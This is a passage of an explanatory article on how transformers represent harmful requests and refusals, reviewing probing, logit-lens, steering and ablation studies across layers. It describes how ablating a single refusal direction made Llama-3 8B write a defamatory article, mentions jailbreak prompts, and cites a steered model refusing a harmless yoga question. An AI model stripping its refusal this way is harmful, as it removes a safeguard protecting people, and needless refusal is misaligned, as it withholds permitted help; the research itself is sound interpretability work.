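# Whether Transformers Detect Harmful Concepts Early and Decide What to Do About Them Late

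## What does it mean for a transformer to detect harm early and decide late?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It passes text through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Pretraining on large amounts of text teaches a model to make these predictions. Post-training then turns it into a chat model, which follows instructions and refuses some requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons.

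Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside transformers between input and output, have often found that a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, show that a request is harmful before they show that a refusal will follow. This finding underlies the claim that transformers detect harm early and decide late. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) defend a version of the claim in which recognition happens mainly in the attention components of early layers and refusal mainly in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) of late ones.

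"Detect" and "decide" are figures of speech here. A network detects harm when its activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones. It has decided once nothing the remaining layers might do with that information would change the type of its reply (a refusal, an answer, an evasion). Making the second definition precise requires some formal tools.

### One request, from tokens to reply

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, for a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. The model refused, beginning its reply with "I cannot create content that defames".

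Before the network sees such a request, software cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and wraps them in a chat template, a set of fixed formatting tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Two positions are important: the last instruction token, which is the final token of the user's request, and the last template token, which is the final formatting token before the reply. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) points out that the last instruction token is the first place where a representation of the whole request can exist, because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The template tokens after it are the same for every request, so anything that distinguishes one request from another at those positions must have come from earlier tokens.

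For each token the network keeps a vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a stored representation of the token (its embedding). Every layer adds to this vector twice. Write $x_\ell(t)$ for the residual stream at token position $t$ after layer $\ell$, with $x_0(t)$ as the embedding. Then

$$x'_\ell(t) = x_{\ell-1}(t) + a_\ell(t), \qquad x_\ell(t) = x'_\ell(t) + m_\ell(t).$$

The attention update $a_\ell(t)$ gathers information from other tokens. The MLP update $m_\ell(t)$ comes from a small network inside the layer, a multilayer perceptron, which works on one token at a time. Leaving out a rescaling step that precedes each of them, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give their standard forms as

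$$a_\ell(t) = \sum_{r} W_O^r W_V^r \sum_{s \le t} A^r_{t,s}\, x_{\ell-1}(s), \qquad m_\ell(t) = W_2\,\sigma\!\left(W_1 x'_\ell(t) + b_1\right) + b_2.$$

The index $r$ runs over attention heads, which operate in parallel. Each head computes weights $A^r_{t,s}$ that set how much position $t$ copies from position $s$, and the matrices $W_V^r$ and $W_O^r$ determine what the head copies and where in the vector it puts the copy. In the MLP, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ lets the update respond to one combination of features but not another.

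Because layers only ever add, the final vector is a plain sum:

$$x_L(t) = x_0(t) + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(a_k(t) + m_k(t)\right).$$

Researchers can study this subject because they can split the sum into its terms and ask which layer, and which of that layer's two updates, contributed a given signal.

After the last layer $L$, the model rescales the vector at the last template token $T$ and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$. The result is one score, or logit, per vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

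$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x_L(T))\right).$$

The software draws the first token of the reply from this distribution. For the heroin request, that token is "I". The software then adds it to the input and runs it through all the layers to produce the next token.

The claim that a transformer detects harm early and decides late is informative only if the response is still open after the network has recognised the harm. This means that some change made at that point, with the recognition already in place, would turn the refusal into an answer. Two other readings are trivially true and don't explain how refusal works. Every transformer decides late in the sense that its first reply token comes from the last layer, whether it is refusing a request or choosing between "Paris" and "London" as the capital of France. The decision is also early in a trivial sense, because the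 computation is deterministic apart from the random sampling of tokens, so the request fixes the outcome before layer 1.

### Instruments

To find out whether activations carry a property, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as its input. A linear probe for harm computes

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot x_\ell(t) + b)$$

and learns $w$ and $b$ from requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Its output serves as a harm reading. The usual measure of quality is the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one:

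$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\left(s(\text{harmful}) > s(\text{harmless})\right),$$

with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A direction does a similar job without training. One averages the activations over a set of harmful requests, averages them over a set of harmless ones, and subtracts:

$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x_\ell(p) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} x_\ell(p).$$

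Here $H$ and $B$ are the sets of harmful and harmless requests, and $x_\ell(p)$ is the residual stream for request $p$ at a chosen token. Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind. Let $\hat r$ be the same direction scaled to length 1. The dot product $\hat r \cdot x$ then measures how far a new request's activations $x$ lie along that direction.

The same direction can also serve as a lever. Steering adds it to the activations while the model runs, and ablation removes whatever component the activations have along it:

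$$\text{steering: } x \leftarrow x + \alpha r, \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } x \leftarrow x - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot x).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. With one such direction ablated at every layer and token, Llama-3 8B wrote the heroin article.

The logit lens reads a half-finished computation in the vocabulary of the output. *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, introduced it: take the residual stream after some middle layer and apply the output step as though that layer were the last, $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x_\ell(t))$. In GPT-2 the very early layers often gave nonsense, the next ones gave guesses of roughly the right kind, and the guesses then converged on the final prediction, sometimes long before the end. There were exceptions. When a passage called for the word "plasma" a second time, it reached the top only in the very last layers.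 Weng and colleagues turn the lens into a measure of the refusal signal by comparing a set $\mathcal{R}$ of tokens typical of refusals with a set $\mathcal{C}$ typical of compliance:

$$\mathrm{RES}(x) = \log \sum_{v \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_v(x)} - \log \sum_{v \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_v(x)},$$

where $z_v(x)$ is the lens's logit for token $v$. The change in this score across a single update shows how much that update pushed towards refusal. A low score in an early layer calls for some care, however. Middle layers may store information in a format that the output matrix cannot read, and a refusal in preparation would then go unseen. The tuned lens, a later variant, learns a correction for each layer to reduce this mismatch.

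### A toy network

Suppose a network has six layers and a residual stream of two numbers, one for harm and one for refusal. The table shows both numbers at the last template token as it passes through the layers, for two requests. All the values are invented.

| After layer | What the layer adds | Harmful request (harm, refusal) | Harmless request (harm, refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
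| 1 | attention: 1 to harm, for both requests | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | attention: 2 to harm, harmful request only | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | attention: 0.5 to harm, harmful request only | (3.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 4 | attention: 0.5 to harm, harmful request only | (4, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 5 | MLP: adds (harm − 2) to refusal | (4, 2) | (1, −1) |
| 6 | MLP: doubles refusal | (4, 4) | (1, −2) |

The network refuses if the final refusal value is above zero. From layer 2 on, a probe can perfectly separate the two requests by their harm values, which are 3 and 1. Both requests have a refusal value of zero until layer 5, where the MLP converts the harm value into a refusal value. Routing refers to this learned step from a recognised concept to a type of response.

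If we ablate the harm value once, after layer 4, the harmful request enters layer 5 as (0, 0). The MLP adds −2 to the second value, layer 6 doubles it to −4, and the network answers. If we ablate the harm value after layer 5 instead, the state becomes (0, 2), which layer 6 doubles to (0, 4), and the network refuses. Ablating the harm value therefore prevents the refusal only if it is done before layer 5.

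The toy example also shows a problem with using the difference of means. After layer 2, the difference between the two requests is (2, 0), a pure harm direction. After layer 5, it is (3, 3), half harm and half refusal. A researcher who uses the same method and labels to compute "the harm direction" from late activations will get a mixture, and steering with it will produce refusals without showing which component caused them. The problem is worse in real networks because their residual streams have thousands of dimensions, many layers write to the same direction, and the researcher doesn't know in advance which directions represent harm and refusal.

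### Readable, used, settled

"The model detects harm at layer 2" can assert three things of increasing strength, and each needs a different kind of experiment.

The weakest is that harm is readable: the activations at that point contain enough information to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe with a high AUROC supports this and nothing more. Information can sit in the residual stream without any later layer touching it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrated as much for small language networks: *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that they came to encode linguistic properties incidentally, and that probes recovered a property well above chance even where it was random noise with respect to the task. (Whether a harm probe picks up harm or merely alarming vocabulary is a separate worry.)

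A model uses its harm reading if its response depends on that reading. Evidence for this has to come from interventions: steering, ablation, or activation patching, in which the researcher copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If removing the harm reading makes refusals disappear, and removing a random direction of the same size does not, the model was using something along the harm direction. A null result is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues note that unchanged behaviour does not prove the information was unused, because the network may hold a second copy or reach the same result by another route. Positive results are also imperfect evidence, since a strong intervention can disturb several features at once.

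The strongest claim is that the response is settled. Because the whole computation is deterministic, "settled" only has meaning relative to a specific change that the response is supposed to withstand. A natural test is to make the same change at successive layers and find the depth at which it stops affecting the response. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports such a test. Removing the harmful content from the activations of a Llama model lowered its refusal measure by 0.12 at layer 8 and by 0.20 at layer 14, but at layer 16 the effect was 0.014, indistinguishable from zero. In OLMo, a model from the research institute AI2, the same removal at layer 16 still had an effect of 0.62. So by layer 16 the response was settled against removal in Llama but not in OLMo. Even in Llama it was not settled against addition, since adding harmful content at layer 16 still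 raised refusal by 0.14.

Another way to run such a sweep is to transplant a whole state. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) ran Pythia-6.9B on a sentiment question, answered "positive" or "negative", and copied the activations at the answer position into a run on an exam question with options A to D. After a transplant in the early layers, the model still answered with one of the four letters. After a transplant beyond a transition layer, it answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative". This is good evidence that the type of answer was open at first and fixed later. Applied to refusal, though, the method can make the decision appear earlier than it is. In the toy network, moving the harmful request's state after layer 2 into the harmless run gives (3, 0), which ends in a refusal, although no layer has yet written anything on the refusal axis.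 The transplant carried over the cause of the refusal, and the remaining layers then produced the refusal itself. A sweep that removes only the harm reading does not have this problem.

Interventions on single components can mislead in the other direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) swapped the output of one attention head at a time, at the final token, between prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered. This flipped the response only occasionally, and only when the head was in a late layer. The paper suggests that many layers may contribute to the refusal. If so, failing to flip the response by changing one component is weak evidence about whether the decision was made there.

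### Early in what?

"Early" has three senses as well, and papers on the subject do not always say which one they mean.

In this claim, "early" and "late" refer to depth, the number of layers a computation has passed through. A layer number means little without the total, since layer 16 is halfway through a 32-layer model but a fifth of the way through an 80-layer one. Layers in different models also seem to correspond by relative depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, fitted linear maps from each layer of a shallow Qwen model to each layer of a deeper, separately trained one, and found the best matches at the same relative depth.

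Position in the prompt refers to which token is examined. A harm reading at the last instruction token comes earlier in the text than a refusal signal at the last template token, but both may come from the same layer, or the harm reading may come from a deeper one. Position and depth are partly related, because attention in layer $\ell+1$ reads what other tokens held after layer $\ell$. Information that moves from the instruction to the template therefore arrives at least one layer deeper than it started, and no information moves from the template back to the instruction. Finding harm at the last instruction token and refusal at the last template token is thus consistent with the early–late picture but does not establish it.

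"Early" and "late" can also refer to position in the generated text, which matters most for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Researchers can measure how many sentences pass before the outcome is fixed without examining the network's internals. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes a method that cuts the chain of thought after its first sentence, has the model write ten new continuations from there, grades the replies, and repeats this after each later sentence. The response is settled at the point where the continuations start to agree. Even an ordinary chat model's response can remain unsettled after the first token, since "I" may begin "I cannot" or "I can help".

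Each generated token is fed back into the first layer, so a signal that appears in the late layers for one token becomes input to the early layers for the next. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in a multilingual model, adding a harm direction at layer 10 made refusal words more likely at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and never reached the output. Adding the direction again at every generated token restored refusals, with a recovery score of 0.65. Testing only a single pass would have wrongly suggested that the harm reading has no influence on refusal in this model.

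### Stages of processing

The idea that layers divide work by depth predates the research on harm. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, probed the 24 layers of BERT, a text encoder from Google, and found that information became readable in this order: parts of speech, sentence structure, who did what to whom, and which phrases refer to the same thing. The order held on average, but individual sentences could differ. In a sentence about a player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto a city and switched to the sports team only after they had identified it as the thing being smoked. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) confirmed the rough order in a monolingual and a multilingual model, but found that information about parts of speech was spread over different layers, and left open whether the same holds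 for the other tasks. For models that generate text, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed four stages: joining word fragments into words, building up features of meaning, turning these into candidate next tokens from about halfway, and sharpening the choice at the end. They also warned that the boundaries are fuzzy and that stages overlap. Later work supports parts of this account. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the joining of fragments to layer 1 in Llama2-7B and found that it took between one and ten layers across twelve models, depending largely on how the model encodes word order. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B and saw almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, although those layers did matter for the token being predicted. If harmfulness is a feature of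 meaning like any other, it should become readable once the fragments have been joined into words and well before the second half of the layers has finished working on the output. But these findings are averages over ordinary text, and none of the experiments measured harm or refusal.

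## At what depth can harm be read, and is it more than alarming words?

Experiments since 2024 have found that probes can separate harmful requests from harmless ones within the first few layers, at least on easy data. Researchers disagree about what the probes detect there. A harmful request usually also has a harmful topic, typical phrasing and some alarming vocabulary, and any of these would be enough to distinguish it from a request for a recipe.

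### The three-stage account

The best-known early result comes from *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers merged malicious questions from three public benchmarks, had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write normal questions for comparison, and sampled 500 prompts, holding out 30% for testing. At every layer, they trained a linear classifier and a small network with 100 hidden neurons on the residual stream at the final token. They tested models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Both classifiers were close to chance on the embeddings, but accuracy approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% a few layers later. Accuracy rose in much the same way in base models, which have had no safety training, as in chat models. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones during pretraining.

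They then applied the logit lens to the chat models. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the first few layers decoded to nonsense. Around layers 16 to 24, normal requests decoded to words with a positive tone and malicious ones to words with a negative tone, and the last layers turned these into the opening of an answer or a refusal. The base model showed no such tone. Zhou and colleagues proposed that early layers classify the request, middle layers associate that classification with a positive or negative tone, and late layers turn it into words. They also measured how consistently a model's middle layers decoded to the same few tokens across malicious prompts. Across seven chat models, this consistency correlated at −0.81 with the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and at −0.52 with compliance on plain malicious requests. Seven models is a small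 sample, but the negative correlations fit the proposed account.

The evidence for the first stage is the probe curve, which is weaker than it looks. The last template token has the same embedding for every request, and no classifier can separate identical vectors. The near-chance score on the embeddings is therefore not proof that the classifiers could not overfit, although Zhou and colleagues took it as such. In a three-way test with normal, malicious and jailbreak prompts, the linear classifier scored exactly 0.313 on the embeddings of all ten models, which is what a constant input would produce. The jump in accuracy after the first layer shows that attention has by then copied something about the request to the final token.

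What probes detect in early layers need not be harm. *It's How You Ask* (2026) trained probes to detect a stylistic feature, gender-associated phrasing. Their accuracy rose from about 0.50 on the embeddings to 0.962 after one layer and stayed above 0.960 through layer 28. The malicious and normal questions in Zhou's data also differ in style, because the malicious ones came from benchmarks and two language models wrote the normal ones. A probe that had only learned to recognise GPT-4's prose could have produced the same accuracy curve.

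Scores in the early layers also depend on the classifier. In the three-way test on Llama-3-70B, an 80-layer model, the linear classifier scored 0.722 after the first layer and reached 0.971 only after six. The small network scored 0.973 after the first layer, so the information was already present, but the linear classifier could not yet extract all of it. The test is weak evidence for Zhou and colleagues' inference that jailbreaks do not evade detection in the early layers, because jailbreak prompts often contain strings of gibberish or long role-play set-ups and look unlike both of the other classes.

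### Curves that keep rising

Later studies found that probe accuracy rose more slowly with depth. *NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes for harmfulness on 3,600 prompts from a dataset in which jailbreak techniques disguise the requests. Accuracy was lowest in shallow layers, at 76%, and peaked at 93% in later ones.

The peak came even later for posts about self-harm. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) probed every layer of four small chat models with 16 to 34 layers, using 400 social media posts from one dataset and 600 from another. The AUROC was always highest in the last layer or the one before it. It reached 0.70 to 0.82 on the first dataset, which contains a lot of figurative language, and 0.92 to 0.97 on the second. On the first dataset, even the best layer's probes missed posts that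 discussed self-harm metaphorically or in a news or legal context, and they raised false alarms on mental health advocacy, content warnings and descriptions of somebody else's crisis.

In both studies, the two classes came from the same collection of texts, so differences in authorship helped the probes less than they helped Zhou's. This may be why the curves start lower. However, the tasks also differ, since classifying a post about self-harm is not the same as classifying a request.

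Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros also computed the difference-of-means direction at each layer and compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The mean cosine was 0.76 to 0.92 between adjacent layers, but only 0.14 to 0.38 between the first third of the layers and the last third. The direction that separates the classes in layer 3 evidently does not stay the same through to the end, and the early and late directions may reflect different properties.

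### A slur in four sentences

As early as the embeddings, a probe can detect that a text contains a slur, but not how the slur is being used. For example, a slur S has the same embedding in all four of these sentences: "Get out, you S", "He called me an S, so I reported him", "I am proud to be an S" and "S is a word I never want to hear again".

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to recover the identity of the token at each position and found this easiest in the earliest layers and hardest around mid-depth. A probe that relies on vocabulary can therefore identify words most easily in the same early layers where the model is claimed to judge harm.

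Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applies this distinction to moderation, noting that people who object to hateful language often have to quote it, so a system that reacts to the words will flag them along with the people they are answering. Reclaimed use is a further case, which *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) defines as an expression of pride, camaraderie or shared identity among members of the group that has reclaimed the word. The paper adds that members can also use the word to disparage one another.

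In a model that generates text, attention lets the vector at a slur reflect only the context that precedes it. In "He called me an S", the words "called me" come before the slur, so the vector at S can reflect that the slur is being quoted. In "S is a word I never want to hear again", the relevant context comes after the slur, so no layer can register it at S, and a probe can find it only at later tokens. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) points out that whether a use is harmful often depends on who is speaking. If the text does not reveal that, even deeper layers can't determine whether the use is harmful.

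Some context can be detected from nearby words alone, though. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) introduces a test set of 144 items in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, in which the same slurs appear either as insults or in sentences condemning them. With the slurs masked, classifiers that use only words and letters had to rely on cues such as "mat bolo" (don't say) and "galat" (wrong). The best one reached a pair consistency of 0.82, meaning that it labelled about four pairs in five correctly. It recognised all 72 condemnations and missed 14 of the 72 insults. A single layer of attention that copies a nearby "don't say" to the final token could therefore get most of these items right without representing who is insulting whom. A probe that separates use from mention in an early layer would still have to beat a word-counting classifier before its success could count as evidence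 that the layer represents more than such cues.

Nobody seems to have published a study that traces the different uses of slurs through the layers. The closest evidence is about toxicity and hate speech in general.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trained a toxicity probe on pairs of sentences, one toxic and the other a detoxified rewriting. They argued that keywords could not help the probe because both sentences have the same topic. This rules out topic words, but most of what a rewriting removes is abuse, so abusive words could still help. To find what drove the probe's score, they replaced the MLPs of Gemma-2-2B with a dictionary of features, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of input, and traced the score back through them. Two features in the first layer carried most of the signal, one responding to insults to a person's intelligence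 and the other to strong expletives and slurs. Palit and colleagues call the circuit "lexically grounded".

The same study could also be cited as evidence of late detection. The probe's average score on toxic text rose most steeply at layer 22 of 26, and at layer 14 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B, although a probe could already separate the classes in early layers. Residual vectors tend to get longer as layers add to them, which alone can increase the score, so a steep rise does not necessarily mean that the model has gained new information. The score also appeared to have little to do with the model's next word. When Palit and colleagues removed the features that contributed only to the probe's score in Gemma, the average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the predicted next token did not change on any prompt.

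*GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) located toxicity in the middle of the network instead. It translated MLP outputs for toxic and non-toxic text into vocabulary, much as the logit lens does. The difference between the two sets of outputs consisted mainly of context words in the first two layers, toxic words in the middle layers, and symbols and function words in the last layers. This need not conflict with Palit's finding, because a first-layer feature can respond to a slur in the input even if the vector it writes does not yet translate into toxic words.

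If understanding context takes more layers, hate speech without slurs should take more layers to detect. Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025) tested this in *HatePrototypes* on BERT and on OPT-125M, a small text generator, both with 12 layers and both fine-tuned to detect hate. At each layer, they averaged the activations of hateful posts and of harmless posts separately, then assigned each new post to the nearer average. Macro-F1, an accuracy score on which guessing between two classes gives roughly 50, was between 46 and 61 at layer 1 and between 74 and 82 at layer 12. They then stopped processing each post at the first layer where it was clearly more similar to one average than to the other. Most posts from a dataset of implied stereotypes stopped between layers 9 and 12, while many from a dataset of explicit hate stopped earlier.

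The averages only partly support that contrast. OPT needed 10.2 layers for the implied stereotypes and 9.5 for the explicit hate, but only 8.5 for a second dataset of implicit hate. Fine-tuning also makes the results harder to interpret, since it trained these models to have the answer ready at the last layer. A chat model has no such pressure to delay detecting harm until the end.

### Why a perfect score can mean nothing

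Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied political censorship by testing whether models represent questions about Tiananmen, Tibet or Xinjiang as sensitive. He trained linear probes to tell 24 such prompts from 24 matched prompts about other subjects, and in nine models the probes reached 100% accuracy at every layer he examined. He then ran the controls that most probe studies leave out, training the same kind of probe to tell food from technology, science from history, and geography from music. These probes also reached 100% accuracy at every layer.

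He went on to shuffle the labels, so that "sensitive" and "control" meant nothing. In Qwen3-8B the probes still reached 100% from layer 3 onwards. The reason is algebraic. Write the 48 activation vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$ with 4,096 columns, and let $y$ be any list of 48 labels, each $+1$ or $-1$. If the rows are linearly independent, as 48 different prompts in so many dimensions nearly always are, then

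$$w = X^\top (X X^\top)^{-1} y \quad\text{gives}\quad Xw = X X^\top (X X^\top)^{-1} y = y.$$

When the dimensions far outnumber the training prompts, some set of weights reproduces every label exactly, whatever the labels are, so accuracy on those prompts is uninformative. Frank's probes included a small penalty on large weights, but it made no practical difference.

Testing on prompts outside the training set removes this problem, since probes with shuffled labels fell to about 50% there. Frank's strictest test trained probes on five of the six sensitive topics and tested them on the sixth. At each model's best layer, the probes for eight models scored between 93.8% and 100%, so they had found something the topics share. However, Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. In a band of layers fixed beforehand (40% to 75% of the depth), GLM-4 fell from 94.8% to 78.8% and Phi-4-mini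 from 99.0% to 83.3%. The sensitive prompts also all concern China, so a probe could be detecting that instead of sensitivity.

Zhou and colleagues tested on held-out prompts, so shuffled labels would not have reproduced their result. But their test prompts came from the same sources as their training prompts, so any difference between the sources was present in both sets.

### New datasets, and harmless prompts that sound dangerous

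In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate ordinary instructions from one benchmark's malicious prompts, then tested them on malicious prompts from another benchmark, AdvBench. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Layer | New prompts, same datasets | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | first | 94.2 | 24.0 |
| | middle | 99.7 | 38.4 |
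| | last | 99.6 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | first | 97.9 | 23.3 |
| | middle | 99.6 | 31.7 |
| | last | 99.5 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | first | 97.1 | 32.5 |
| | middle | 99.9 | 46.0 |
| | last | 99.6 | 43.4 |

AdvBench contains only malicious prompts, so the last column shows the share that the probe caught. The middle and last layers did better than the first in every model, by 8 to 18 percentage points, so whatever carries over to new data is stronger deeper in the network. Wang and colleagues, however, stress that the probes fail similarly at all depths.

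Further experiments, mostly on the last layer, showed what the probes had learned. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, scored between 84% and 100% on the original datasets, and usually above 95%. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B classed only 20.6% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the figure rose to 96.0%. The probe was reacting largely to the way people phrase requests in such benchmarks. Vocabulary also played a part, as the false-alarm rate was 40% to 80% on the harmless half of XSTest, which includes prompts such as "How to kill a Python process".

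Even so, the same three models answered correctly on 96.5% to 100% of prompts when asked outright whether each was safe. Wang and colleagues infer that the models have knowledge of harm that the probes fail to detect. The inference is plausible, but the test was easy. It used ordinary instructions and openly malicious prompts, which keyword spotting also classifies well, so the bread questions would have been a better test.

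Accuracy on new data also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of failure. A probe may rank harmless prompts above harmful ones, or it may rank them correctly while all its scores have shifted past the threshold. AUROC measures only the ranking. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) reports accuracy and AUROC for four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and finds both kinds of failure.

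His training data were all of XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that use the same alarming words. For example, it includes prompts about killing a Python process and about killing a person. He divided the prompts into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts, and always tested on a group that the probe had not seen. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931. The best classifier that used only the text, which relied on sequences of three to five letters, reached 0.728, so alarming words can't account for the gap.

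The gap narrowed on another benchmark, OR-Bench, where the probes had to separate toxic requests from benign ones that sound harmful. The text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669, 0.702, 0.747 and 0.840. The uncertainty range of the weakest probe, for Llama-3.1-8B, overlapped with the text classifier's. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic requests and 29% to 42% of the benign ones that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench requests.

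When Tsatsos compared the same toxic requests with ordinary instructions instead of benign but alarming ones, the same probes had AUROCs of 0.944 to 0.998. Most published layer curves use this kind of easy comparison, which helps to explain the scores near 100% in earlier work.

### Depth with the words held constant

Tsatsos also comes closest to measuring the depth at which harm can be read from more than vocabulary. For each test group, he searched all layers and kept the one that worked best on the other seven groups. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, seven of the eight choices fell on layers 17 to 19 of 28. In Llama-3.1-8B they ranged from 12 to 23 of 32, in Qwen2.5-14B from 27 to 45 of 48, and in Qwen2.5-32B six of the eight fell on layer 43 of 64. Nearly all the chosen layers are between about 40% and 95% of the way through the network. He selected the best layer rather than the first adequate one,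 so shallower layers may hold some of the same information.

Work on narrower kinds of harm points to similar depths. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 categories, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons, on the attention updates of Llama-3.1-8B. The probes did well at almost every layer on test data similar to their training data. On HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts, they did well only in intermediate layers and misclassified too many prompts as safe near the first and last layers. The five best layers were 11, 12, 16, 19 and 24 of 32. The harmless prompts in this test were school mathematics problems, so the results show that mid-depth probes can recognize new harmful prompts but give little evidence about whether they detect more than alarming words. The words that activated the racial-hate probe most strongly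 at layer 19 included "quantify", "wants" and "within". The probes detected far fewer of the HarmBench prompts in Qwen2-7B.

The best evidence for earlier detection comes from Frank's held-out topics. In Qwen3-8B, probes trained on the other topics classified the Tiananmen and COVID prompts perfectly by layer 3, less than a tenth of the way through the model. Accuracy on the Tibet prompts was 62.5% in layers 6 to 9 and peaked at 87.5% only at layer 12, about a third of the way through. Each held-out topic had at most eight prompts, so a single prompt changes accuracy by at least 12.5 percentage points. The early probes were also detecting political subject matter, which is often easy to identify from vocabulary.

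On present evidence, a signal of topic or wording is available within the first few layers. Evidence for a harm signal that holds up when harmless prompts use the same alarming words starts at roughly 40% of the depth, and even there the signal is far from reliable. Shallower layers have not been tested this way. Testing every layer on prompts with matched vocabulary, and comparing the results with a text-only classifier, would settle the matter. If harm becomes readable only at around 40% of the depth, the three-stage account changes. Zhou and colleagues saw a positive or negative tone emerge around layers 16 to 24 of 32, which is about where Tsatsos's probes worked best in a model of the same depth. Recognising harm, as opposed to a dangerous subject, might then overlap with the start of the response instead of preceding it by a dozen layers.

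## Does the model represent harmfulness separately from its decision to refuse?

The toy network had one number for harm and another for refusal, but that separation was an assumption. Researchers have often treated the two as a single quantity in real models. If they are right, it makes no sense to say that transformers detect harm early and decide late, because detecting the harm and preparing the refusal would be the same event.

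### One direction with two names

Experiments by Arditi and colleagues made it plausible that models represent harmfulness and the decision to refuse as a single quantity. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at every layer and at every template token after the request, then kept the one direction that best controlled refusal. Removing this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B normally lists three health benefits of yoga when asked, but with the direction added it refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

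Arditi and colleagues called this vector the refusal direction. Others took it to represent harmfulness, and used the position of a request's activations along it to predict how harmful the request was. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) names the vector after both refusal and harmfulness. Naming it after harmfulness is natural because it is computed by subtracting activations on harmless requests from activations on harmful ones. The yoga reply also seems to support that name, since the model wrote as if yoga had become dangerous. But a model that has learned to refuse with stock phrases about danger could write the same sentence even if its representation of the request's harmfulness had not changed.

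More data of the same kind cannot decide between the two readings. Suppose that harm adds a vector $u$ to the activations and a coming refusal adds a vector $v$. Let $h$ be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and let $f$ be 1 if the model will refuse and 0 if it will answer. The average activations for each kind of request are then

$$\bar{x}(h, f) = c + h\,u + f\,v.$$

Chat models refuse nearly all the openly harmful requests in standard test sets and answer nearly all the harmless ones. The difference of means therefore compares $h = f = 1$ with $h = f = 0$:

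$$\bar{x}(1,1) - \bar{x}(0,0) = u + v.$$

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the sum, but doesn't split it. To do that, one needs the requests on which models make mistakes:

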